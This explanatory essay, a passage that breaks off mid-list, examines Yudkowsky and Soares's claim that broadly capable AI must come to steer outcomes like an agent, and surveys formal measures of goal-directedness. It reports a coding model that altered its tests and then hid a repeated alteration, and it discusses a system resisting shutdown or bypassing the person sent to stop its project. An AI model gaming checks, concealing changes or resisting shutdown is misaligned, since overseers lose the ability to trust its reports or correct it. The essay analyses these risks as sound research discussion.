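# Whether General Skill in a Learning System Requires a Drive to Steer Outcomes

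## The claim and its three versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that an AI system cannot become broadly capable without coming to behave as though it wants things. The claim matters for how dangerous advanced AI would be. People often argue that very capable machines would be safe because they would be tools that answer questions, draw up designs and do nothing else. If Yudkowsky is right, such tools are impossible above a certain level of ability.

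He summarised the claim in an interview. He said that an AI system pushed far enough, especially with anything resembling present methods, becomes capable by becoming general. It starts to have preferences of its own at about the same point, because "that is how you get to be general". He argued that nothing becomes creative across a great many problems unless something like a preference or a goal inside it organises its problem solving. In his view, this develops as training makes systems more capable, without any programmer putting it there.

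The argument has four steps. Power comes from generality, generality needs an organiser, the organiser resembles a preference, and ordinary training produces the organiser without anyone aiming for it. The first step is the least disputed. The third is ambiguous, because "preference" can mean a temporary goal or a lasting one. Anything that solves a problem has the goal of solving it while it works on it, much as a chatbot has the goal in its prompt for the length of a reply. Saying that a machine has a preference that lasts after the problem is gone is a much stronger claim, and the interview remark does not distinguish the two.

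Eliezer Yudkowsky had stated the ideas behind the claim by 2018. In a conversation transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he described intelligence as narrowing down the future towards outcomes more like the ones you want, and said humans can do this across an unusually wide range of problems. In September 2021 he argued about the nature of capable problem solvers with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. In November 2023 his MIRI colleague Nate Soares claimed in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that AI systems' failure at long projects and their lack of want-like behaviour were more or less one fact. The third chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about this subject. The chapter's online companion, *Learning to Want*, gives its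 thesis: building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things", where wanting means reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes and implies nothing about feelings. Yudkowsky has also discussed the idea on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, and the forum thread *Foyle's Shortform* reproduces a remark from that episode that some people find it hard to accept that a machine ends up with motivations of its own.

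### How these systems learn

To make a modern AI system, engineers write a large network containing billions of adjustable numbers, and a procedure that adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the network does well on some measure. They do not write the system's behaviour line by line. Soares, in an interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, said that people grow these systems, and that a strange alien organism is a better comparison than a traditional computer program.

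The result is a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy takes in a position and outputs a move, while a language model's takes in the text so far and outputs the next fragment of a word. The term doesn't imply purpose, since a list of canned replies is also a policy.

Two ways of training a policy matter here. The first is prediction training, in which a network goes through a very large archive of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. This is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Because the network's outputs have no effect on the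 archive, this is passive learning, which means learning from data that the learner's own actions did not influence. A language model that has had only this training is called a base model. A base model continues text. Given the first half of a laboratory report, it will write a plausible second half, whether or not the experiment would have come out that way.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, its action changes what it sees next, and it acts again. At some point the training procedure scores the results. If the scores are r₁, r₂, …, r_T, the procedure adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of their sum by strengthening whatever produced the high-scoring runs. This bears on the dispute because, on long tasks, runs in which the system hits an obstacle and gets back on course tend to score better than runs in which it stalls. The procedure therefore strengthens whatever in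 the network produced the recovery.

Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives a popular picture of this in its review of the debate with Ngo. Engineers tell a chess program to drive a number in its memory as high as possible, and they raise the number every time the program wins. The trouble starts once changing the number directly is easier than winning at chess. The example makes the danger vivid, but it assumes that the trained policy aims at this number, its score, which needs to be shown. In many set-ups the policy never observes the score. The training procedure uses the score to alter the network and then discards it. The finished policy might aim at the score, at checkmate, at some habit that went along with both in training, or at nothing much. Which of these is true has to be investigated, because it does not follow from the training method.

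Developers of AI assistants usually combine the two, training a base model first and then adding further stages, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. They then put the model inside a scaffold, a program that calls it repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its actions, such as running code or ordering from a supplier. The scaffold makes it harder to say what "the system" is, because a model that does nothing until called can be part of an arrangement that runs for weeks.

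General skill is competence that carries over to many kinds of task, including kinds absent from training. In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky illustrated it by saying that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans can even operate on the Moon, which is nothing like the place where they evolved. Generality comes in degrees, and Yudkowsky has said that fully general humans would be as good at coding as they are at running or throwing. It is also different from having a lot of knowledge. Language models are useful partly because they have absorbed so much of the internet, but a system that has absorbed every published protocol for purifying a protein may still be unable to purify one for which all of those protocols fail.

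The same conversation contains a possible counterexample to the later claim. Yudkowsky said that humanity's only competitor in general optimisation is natural selection, which built the beavers and the bees. Natural selection has no mind and doesn't learn the way an animal does. Either it is a very general process with no preferences, or it has something like a preference for reproductive success, but only in a very weak sense of "preference". Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that natural selection is extremely slow, and that his claim concerns systems that solve problems by learning within a useful span of time.

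### Three claims in one

The interview version conflates three claims that need different arguments and on which different evidence bears. Here, steering means bringing about a particular kind of outcome from many starting points and despite varied obstacles. A target is the outcome a system steers towards.

1. The performance claim: doing hard, general, long tasks requires steering.
2. The acquisition claim: only a system that is already disposed to steer, or that becomes so while learning, can learn general skills.
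3. The standing-target claim: a system that steers well enough will have standing targets, which it keeps across tasks and prompts whatever anyone asks it to do.

Suppose a company gives an AI system six months to find an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic at room temperature. The system controls the laboratory's robots, can order supplies, and can write to two human technicians. In the third week, a supplier cancels. In the ninth week, the best candidate turns out to be a contaminant. In the fourth month, the company cuts the budget by a third.

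The performance claim looks strong here. No plan made on the first day will survive all those setbacks, so producing the enzyme requires something that brings the work back to that goal after each one. The claim leaves open where this steering comes from. If the head of the laboratory reads every result and decides what to ask next, she does most of the steering and the AI system acts as a consultant. The claim is persuasive for a system that runs the project without her, but even then the steering might belong to the model, to the scaffold, or only to the two together.

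Suppose instead that the performance claim is true and the acquisition claim is false. The company takes a model that learned biochemistry passively, from papers, protocols and instrument logs. It adds a scaffold that gives the model the project log every morning and prompts it for the experiment that would most advance the search. Together, the model and scaffold steer the project for six months. But the model didn't need a disposition to steer in order to learn about enzymes, and if the company deletes the line that states the objective, it is left with something like a very good reference work. Yudkowsky appears to think that passive learning would not get far enough for this, because deep discoveries come from forming hypotheses and testing them. If he is right, the model's skill would fall short at about the point where the project needed a new idea.

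The acquisition claim could also be true while the standing-target claim is false. Suppose reading is not enough, and the company has to put the system through many thousands of simulated projects, scoring the outcomes, before it can do original work. The system comes out of this with a settled disposition to persist, but in whatever goal its current brief sets. Engineers call this a goal-conditioned policy, meaning one that takes a goal as an input and acts to reach whichever goal it is given. The system works hard on the enzyme until the company tells it in July to drop the enzyme and write up the failures, and then it works equally hard on the write-up. When it runs a battery project the next year, nothing in its approach reflects the old enzyme goal.

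If the standing-target claim is also true, the system has a target of its own beneath whatever brief it is given. For example, the simulated projects might have left it with a pull towards results that a grader would mark as a success. When asked to find out whether the candidate enzyme works, it would then lean towards finding that it does. It would do the same with the battery, and an instruction to be sceptical would change its wording more than its choice of experiments. Soares makes a related point in his post, that the targets a capable system pursues need not be those it was trained on or those anyone asked for. In the interview with Mounk, he gives a small present-day example from user reports of a coding model that altered the tests it was supposed to pass, admitted the mistake when the user objected, and then did it again while hiding the change. He takes this as a sign that the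 model in some sense knew what its users wanted and was doing something else. This is weak evidence for a standing target. The reports are anecdotes, and a narrow habit of getting tests to pass, learned where passing tests earned the score, would produce the same behaviour without any aim that carried over to other kinds of work.

The third claim could be true even if the acquisition claim is false. A company might be able to get general skill passively but still choose reinforcement learning because it is cheaper or faster, and so end up with a system that has standing targets.

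### "Must have" and "will probably have"

The published versions also differ in strength. The interview states without qualification that having preferences is how a system becomes general. Soares's version is nearly as strong. He writes that an AI succeeding at long tasks without more want-like behaviour would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise", though he hedges his reasons with "probably" and says the matter is one of degree. The companion to the book uses "will tend to", which allows exceptions.

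A separate argument, based on commercial incentives, reaches a similar-sounding conclusion. A review printed beneath Soares's post describes two groups making the same observation. People worried about AI risk notice that language models do not try hard to pursue long-range goals on their own, and are relieved. Technologists and investors notice that no AI can yet found and run a company, and work to change that. The second group is spending money and making progress, so there is good reason to expect companies to build systems that steer outcomes over long periods. But this is a forecast about what people will choose to build, and it does not show that general skill requires a drive to steer outcomes. The reviewer notes that people could in principle decline to build AIs that pursue long-range goals autonomously, for instance by keeping humans in the loop, despite the economic pressure.

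A single system with broad, original skill and no disposition to steer outcomes would refute the claim of necessity without changing the forecast. If companies trained a thousand agents to be persistent and succeeded, that would confirm the forecast but be very weak evidence of necessity. The two conclusions are easy to confuse when every impressive new system is also an agent, since nobody has put comparable effort into building systems that are not agents.

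The answer determines whether anyone could have very capable AI without a system that treats its overseers as obstacles. Soares worries that a machine good at getting round whatever interferes with its plans will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more interference. If the performance claim fails, people could get the hard work done without such a machine. If only the acquisition claim fails, they could keep the knowledge in one component and the steering in another that they can inspect and switch off. If only the standing-target claim fails, the machine still steers, but towards what its users give it and for as long as they give it. Even then, a system with no lasting aims, four months into the search for an enzyme, might find that the quickest way to get the enzyme is to bypass the person who has come to stop the project.

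## What it means for a system to steer or want

Checking whether a system steers means establishing what outcome it brings about, how many starting points lead there, how varied the obstacles it overcomes are, and whether it is responsible for the result. If it is responsible, the outcome should mostly stop happening when the system is removed or replaced with something that acts at random. Steering is a matter of degree because all of this comes in degrees.

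A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, but it barely steers, because almost any obstacle, such as a matchbox laid across the slope, stops it for good. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in *The Road to Wanting*, a page of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To them, a rock that rolls downhill is only falling, but if an object rolling down a mountain kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in high ravines, they would say it was behaving as though it wanted to be lower.

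### From thermostats to street maps

Yudkowsky and Soares count even simple devices, such as a household thermostat, as steering. Their example switches on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. Inside it, two thin strips of different metals, welded together, bend as the temperature changes and trip one switch or the other, so the thermostat doesn't need to represent the temperature as a number. This keeps the house between 70°F and 74°F through a fairly wide range of weather.

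The thermostat does not predict the effect of switching on the heat, search through possible actions for one that would work, or learn from results. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heating indefinitely, because it cannot detect that the heating should have worked by now. The engineer who designed it predicted what the heater would do, but the device does not represent that prediction in any way.

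Some animals are barely more advanced than this. A Sphex wasp kills a cricket, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch it. In 1915, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. This wasp may have had a purpose, but Yudkowsky and Soares grant that she may instead have been following a slightly higher-level rule about skipping steps when a script stalls.

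On this admittedly speculative account, a beaver can treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work. If the first twigs are rotten and snap, it expects similar-looking twigs to snap too and fetches different ones. A driver who knows the street map is at the top of the scale. She can plot a route between two points she has never connected before, whereas someone who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" can make only one journey. The driver has a world model, which is an internal representation that predicts what leads to what, including the results of actions. She also has a way to search for plans and rate their outcomes.

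Yudkowsky and Soares hold that each small addition of this kind is worth the energy it uses. If planning were useless until it reached the human level, they argue, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's and saved the energy. This is good evidence that planning helps creatures that have to act to eat. It is less relevant to a learner that never acts, which is the case people disagree about in the acquisition claim.

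### Four test cases

The definition of steering refers only to what happens in the world, not to any of this machinery, so the thermostat meets it. It does so only barely, because it holds one quantity steady, overcomes one kind of obstacle, and fails if its thermometer sticks.

A pocket calculator is a tricky case because it displays the right sum for any pair of numbers, which sounds like reaching one outcome from billions of starting points. But it doesn't get past obstacles. If a key sticks and 17 registers as 7, the calculator adds the 7 and does nothing to recover the sum its user wanted.

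Unlike the thermostat, a phone's route planner predicts travel times and searches through possible routes. On its own it doesn't steer, because a list of turns doesn't move anything. Together, the planner and a driver who follows its directions do steer, because the planner finds a new route after every missed turn or closed road, and they reach the destination from anywhere in the city. If a manufacturer replaces the driver with self-driving machinery, a single machine steers, even though the planner's software is unchanged. So steering and planning can each occur without the other.

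In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares uses the example of a blender, which he credits to Yudkowsky. He says nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. That blender easily passes the test because it gets past the wrong fruit, an empty jug and a missing power supply.

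The variety of behaviours matters more than their number. Jonathan Bennett makes this point about animals in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, set off by different things it sees and smells. These behaviours all lead to food, but a purely physiological account is unlikely to find a feature that they share and that the animal's other behaviours lack. A thermostat works by a single mechanism, so talk of its goal adds little to a description of that mechanism. The blender's ejecting an orange and finding a socket have no mechanism in common, and we can't explain why it did both without mentioning the apples.

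### The intentional stance and the triviality objection

A person watching that blender would soon predict its next move by asking what it wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes it as one of three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, so people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. If the clock may not work as designed, for example because someone has filled it with liquid helium, Dennett recommends returning to the physical stance. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation.

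Dennett claimed that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable when treated as a rational agent. He raised an objection himself. The lectern he was speaking from could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett answered that the prediction gives the audience no new predictive power, because they already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to fit.

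That answer seems to make wanting depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett considered Robert Nozick's example of Martians who can predict every human movement from particle physics, without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. They could foresee the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett argued that they would still miss something unless they saw that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

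Any behaviour maximises some utility function, which is a function that assigns a number to each way things could go, with higher numbers for better ones. For any system, one such function gives 1 to the history in which the system does exactly what it in fact does and 0 to every other history. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the point against attempts to derive goal-directedness from theorems about consistent choice. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument, maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because all behaviour does this and not all behaviour is goal-directed.

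The argument is sound, and it rules out saying that a system wants something whenever some goal fits what it does. A usable definition has to restrict which goals count. Researchers have tried requiring the goal to explain the behaviour more simply than a list of reactions would, and they have also tried excluding goals that refer to the system's own actions.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the contest between stances into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs. They describe it as an agent by naming a goal and letting a planner work out what a mostly rational pursuer of that goal would do. Each kind of description covers a whole family of possibilities. Let M_d be the probability that the device family gives to the observed behaviour, averaged over all its members, and M_g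 the corresponding figure for the agent family. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averaging handles the lectern, because a family that could have fitted anything spreads its probability thinly and so gets little credit for fitting what happened. A falling stone is classed as a device, since someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

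Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The devices they allowed reacted only to the square in front of the triangle and its last move. The agents headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The figures below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower figure means a higher probability.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
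|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The triangle that went straight to its balloon had a gap of 6.9, which means odds of nearly a thousand to one. The clumsy triangle still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach, and a set of simple reactions would have been unlikely to get it there.

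In another trial, the triangle headed towards one balloon, then turned and went to another. When agents were assumed to keep a single goal, the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description 64.5. Lower scores are better, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent description's score fell to 30.3, making the same path strong evidence of an agent. The result therefore depends on which goals and reactions the observer thought to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this, saying that every physical system can be described either way and calling their probability subjective.

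### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A graded measure would be more useful than a choice between two labels. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps predict what it does. The paper works through the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end half the time and at the right end the other half.

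1. Draw the causes. The position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese.
2. Name the goal to test, as a utility function. Here, getting the cheese counts +1 and missing it counts −1.
3. Work out how something with that goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming nothing else about it. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. When there is one decision to make, this gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the utility expected from it). The number β is zero for a mouse that moves at random, and it grows without limit as the mouse approaches perfection.
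4. Choose the β whose model best predicts the real mouse. The measure of prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move the mouse made.
5. Subtract the same average for a model that gives every action an equal chance. The remainder is the score, in units called nats.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best-fitting model gives that move a probability of 0.9. The model's formula for this probability is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), so β is about 1.10. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325. Under a model that chooses by coin toss, it is ln 0.5, or −0.693. The difference is 0.37 nats per decision, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese.

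Other values of β do worse. A model that expects the mouse to choose correctly 70% of the time beats chance by only 0.25, and a model of a perfect mouse fails outright because it gives zero probability to the wrong moves the mouse made. The score rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. A mouse that is right 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that is right 90% of the time scores only a little over half the maximum, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 0.64.

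The number can be read as strength of evidence. If the mouse chooses correctly in nine trials out of ten, that record is about forty times as probable under the best-fitting model as under coin-tossing. Problems with more decisions or more options allow higher scores because they give more opportunities to distinguish the behaviour from random choice. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves.

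MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A weather forecaster, however accurate, therefore has no goal-directedness towards rain. The same forecaster could score highly for a goal such as "the forecast matches the weather", which its forecasts do affect. Whether a predictor steers therefore depends on what the supposed goal is.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, which looks like a flaw. MacDermott and colleagues respond that they are measuring whether the result is likely to be an accident, and that one could add a minus sign to the score of anything that does worse than chance.

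### What the score leaves open

The score of 0.37 applies only to the goal of reaching the cheese, not to goals that nobody tested. If the mouse were really following a draught that usually blew from the cheese's end, it would score well for cheese and higher for draughts, but the analyst would find the higher score only by testing for draughts. The measure avoids the triviality objection because the analyst can restrict goals to variables other than the system's own actions. Without that restriction, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

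They also extended the measure to search a whole class of utility functions for the one that best predicts a policy's behaviour, and tested it on a small grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal in the far corner. When they enlarged the goal region from one square towards four, an optimal policy's score for the official goal fell, because more policies would have succeeded and success was therefore weaker evidence of aiming for the goal. The score from the wider search stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well. The goal that best predicts a policy's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one it was optimised for.

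The score also depends on the situations in which it is measured. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move means they spend their time in different parts of the environment. A goal may also predict behavior well in one setting only because it happens to correlate with the real goal there. They suggest that changing the setting and seeing which goal still predicts behavior would help distinguish the two, but they left that to future work.

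The score also does not show whether the mouse represents the goal internally in any form. A mouse that imagines the cheese, considers both directions and picks the better one scores 0.69 if it never errs, and so does a clockwork mouse whose only rule is to turn towards the smell. The two behave identically in a two-way corridor, so no measure of behaviour there could distinguish them. If a wall blocked the direct path, only the mouse that plans would go round it. MacDermott and colleagues said that examining the mechanism might work better than examining behaviour if researchers could read the algorithm a network has learned, but they judged the methods for doing so to be in their infancy.

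### Having a goal, being given one, and how far it reaches

A route planner can plan a route to any of a million destinations, but it has no goal until someone enters one. Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction between steering skill and destination in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the companion. Two minds that predict well will tend to agree, because there is one reality to predict, whereas two equally skilled generals can be on opposite sides of a war. They call the destination a free parameter to warn that making a system more capable does not aim it where people would like. But they also grant that one can teach people to drive regardless of where they want to go. A system might therefore have the skill of steering without a destination, though whether training can produce such a system is a further question.

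A system's target, if it has one, may be standing or supplied for the task. MacDermott and colleagues say that the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions shows up fully only if the instruction is one of the variables its goal can refer to. Suppose that each morning a delivery robot is equally likely to be ordered to the red door or the blue door. If it always obeys, its goal-directedness score for reaching the red door is zero, because it goes there half the time, as it would if it chose at random. Its score for reaching the door named in the order is the full 0.69. A robot that ignores the order and always goes to the red door scores 0.69 for reaching the red door and zero for reaching the door named in the order.

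A robot between these extremes is harder to spot. It might obey every order for the red door and four out of five orders for the blue door, going to the red one on the fifth. It is obedient 90% of the time and scores 0.37 for following orders. A robot with no favourite door that slips at random one time in ten gets the same score. Tested for reaching the red door alone, the first robot scores only 0.02. Tabulating the two kinds of order separately would show its lean towards red, but an overall measure of obedience would not reveal it.

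Targets also differ in how far ahead they lie. A thermostat's target stays in place over time but concerns only the current temperature, while the six-month search for a plastic-eating enzyme has a supplied target that lies months ahead. Short observations cannot easily show how far ahead a system is aiming. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. So a laboratory system that tends Friday's cultures carefully may be aiming only at good cultures on Friday, or it may be aiming at the enzyme in June. To find out, someone would have to arrange that good cultures on Friday no longer helped with the enzyme, and see whether the system still tended them carefully.

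### Fortnow's objection

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks it is a mistake to talk about computers wanting things. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity written after he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he describes a computer as a Turing machine, which follows simple instructions, reads and writes a memory, and produces an output. He argues that such a machine has no wants, even though its behaviour can be too complicated to understand. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like, but says that people should not take their failure to understand an algorithm as evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he attributes that to its training, and he says that treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

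*Machine wanting* (2013), a paper in the philosophy of biology, argues that wants are physical things or events and that no chain of pure logic can end in one. It concludes that no pure-logic machine will ever be goal-directed.

Behaviourists reply that these critics deny something Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed. Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to mean reliable steering, and they add in the companion's *Resources for Chapter 3* that this involves anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. This definition concerns what happens in the world, so a system that follows instructions can still meet it. Readers who commented on Fortnow's post asked whether he thought brains did something other than computation, and whether assistants that flatter their users might be easier to predict from Dennett's intentional stance. Rice's theorem gives these readers some support, because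 when nobody can predict a program from its code, a description in terms of goals may be the best one available. The fact that a system's goals came from training doesn't settle whether it wants anything, since human goals came from evolution and upbringing.

So the reply works against the argument from Turing machines, but Fortnow has a better point. He acknowledges that the book's third chapter claims only that one can reason about AI as though it had wants, and complains that the chapters after it go "all in" and treat a superintelligence as something that acts in its own interest. Their argument depends on the description holding in circumstances that nobody has observed, and an as-if description may not hold there. Someone who said that Fabre's wasp wanted to get the cricket to her young would have predicted her behavior correctly until Fabre started moving the cricket. After that, only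 someone who knew about the script could have predicted what she would do next.

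## The argument from performing long tasks

Fabre had to move the cricket himself to find out that his wasp was following a script. A long project supplies its own interruptions, and Nate Soares's case for the performance claim starts from them. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, his examples of long tasks are large engineering projects of a new kind and a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. He argues that anything able to finish such tasks reliably will behave as though it wants things. The argument has five steps:

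1. Long tasks in a large, partly unobserved world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Nobody can prepare a response to every possible obstacle in advance, so something has to work out responses as the obstacles appear.
3. Whatever finishes such tasks reliably must go back to the same target after each obstacle.
4. Bringing about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite varied obstacles is wanting, in the behaviourist sense.
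5. Whatever finishes long tasks reliably therefore has wants in the behaviourist sense, though Soares adds that these need not match what its makers trained it to pursue.

The statement about what wanting is just defines the word, so no evidence could count against it.

The claim that long tasks run into unforeseen obstacles is empirical, and it is true of only some long tasks. A computer can spend six months calculating digits of pi while hardly anything unexpected happens. A car factory runs for years on machines that could not handle a part of the wrong shape, because standard parts and fixed routines prevent most surprises and people deal with the rest. The argument depends on how many surprises a task involves and how varied they are, and the task's length is only a rough guide to this.

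The claim that a reliable system must return to its target nearly follows from the meaning of the words, although it looks empirical too. As Soares points out, a system that turns to something new at each obstacle will not reliably reach its original target. Suppose the search for a plastic-eating enzyme meets twenty setbacks, and losing sight of the enzyme after any one of them ends the project. A system that gets back on course 90% of the time will finish 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of such projects, while one that does so 99% of the time will finish 82%. A modest gain in persistence can therefore look like a sudden gain in the ability to do long tasks, which fits Soares's view that the ability and the wanting are more or less the same fact and that both come in degrees.

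Soares himself calls the connection almost tautological. To the extent that it is, saying that a successful system "wants" things adds only that it succeeds despite obstacles.

He also uses humans as an example. People who want a good meal keep finding ways to eat well after the animal they used to hunt has died out, and he thinks it is no accident that evolution produced creatures with wants. This is evidence that lasting wants are one way to succeed in a surprising world, but it is weaker evidence that they are the only way, because animals had to look after themselves with nobody to remind them what they were doing.

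### Which obstacles count

Soares says that even a chess program shows a certain type of want-like behaviour, because being able to win however the opponent moves is the same as being able to steer the board into checkmate from wherever the opponent takes it. A reader in the discussion under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* objected that he could tip over the board, swap the pieces or refuse to make the program's moves for it, and the program would do nothing to stop him. He argued that either the program doesn't want to win, in which case a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything, or it does, in which case we learn nothing about what a machine will do in the real world from knowing that it wants something.

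Specifying which obstacles a system can overcome resolves this difficulty. The chess program can overcome any legal move, but it can't stop a person from physically interfering with the game. Soares's conclusion must then be restricted in the same way. Finishing the enzyme search takes an ability to overcome cancelled orders, contaminated samples and a budget cut, but not a laboratory head's decision to end the project, because a project can succeed without ever facing such a decision.

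Soares expects the ability to carry over to attempts at shutting the system down. This is a plausible guess about how a skill generalises, but none of the five steps establishes it. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher whose critical review appears beneath the post, describes two ways it could be wrong. A system might want both to finish the project and to act with integrity, as people often do, and integrity might take priority whenever the two conflict. Alternatively, its builders might give it a want that does not extend to unfamiliar situations where turning on them would benefit it. Byrnes says that both approaches face many difficulties, and that Soares doesn't address either in the post.

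### A reasoner as a compressed plan

Soares argued separately for the step about planning in advance, in an earlier comment that participants in the discussion quoted. He imagines someone trying to replace a working biologist with a plan. The plan has to include instructions for each possible result of the first experiment, then for each possible result of each possible second experiment, and so on.

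Suppose the enzyme search consists of ten experiments in a row, each with four possible outcomes, and the best choice of experiment depends on all the earlier results. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of results. A plan written on the first day would have to specify the next experiment in 349,525 situations (1 + 4 + 16 and so on up to 4⁹), and its writer would have to interpret 1,398,100 hypothetical results. At a day of thought per result, that would take about 3,800 years. A biologist who interprets each result as it arrives has only ten to think about, which takes ten days of thought. Five more experiments would raise the number of possible sequences above a billion.

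Soares concludes that reasoners are a way of compressing plans. The short instruction "Do some science and digest the actual results" can replace the whole tree, if something can carry it out. He adds that a complete plan would be hard to write as well as to store. The right response to a surprising result is often to rethink what the experiment was about, and the plan's writer would have to do this for a vast number of results that never occur.

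This is a strong argument against replacing a reasoner with a list. It gives weaker support to the claim that whatever replaces the list must have a target, because a short rule can also cover an enormous tree of possible histories. Ten temperature readings, each too cold, fine or too hot, make 59,049 possible histories, and a thermostat's two-line rule covers all of them without reasoning about outcomes.

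The forum writer dxu, in *dxu's shortform*, offers a version of the argument that accounts for such rules. In this version, a goal arises when an outcome can be described more simply than an equivalent set of restrictions on the paths leading to it. As tasks get longer, the possible paths multiply and grow more complicated, while the description of the outcome may stay the same length. "An enzyme that breaks down this plastic at room temperature" takes one line to write, however many experiments are needed to find the enzyme. A reasoner, in this version, is a way to turn that description into a choice of action.

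Rules about what to do next are enough for some tasks. A player can play perfect tic-tac-toe by following a handful of short-sighted rules, without searching through possible games. In more complex settings, dxu expects such rules to generally lose to a search guided by the outcome, unless the search needs too much computing power. When computing power is limited, the best method is usually to evaluate intermediate positions with rules of thumb and search for ways to reach the good ones. This mixture still counts as goal-directed on this account.

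Where rules of thumb stop being enough is an empirical question, and chess illustrates why it is hard to answer. People discussing Soares's earlier comment argued about whether a perfect book of chess advice would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Some thought it might, because a principle such as capturing towards the centre sums up good play in many positions, and an ideal book might contain a hundred better principles. Others replied that the beginner would still have to notice the captures and calculate what followed, which no book could do for her. Neither side had measurements to support its view. dxu thinks there is already enough evidence that the long projects AI researchers hope to automate can't be done with rules alone, but doesn't set this evidence out. A trained network can store far more rules than anyone could write down, so the limit may be higher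 than lists and books suggest.

Soares used the compressed plan to argue against oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Someone asks an oracle for a complete plan to achieve something in a chaotic world. In Soares's view, there are four replies it could give:

- It might report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of memory and time. Either way, it is about as useful as a rock.
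- It might supply a plan that involves running a reasoner, and then people have to worry about the reasoner's aims.
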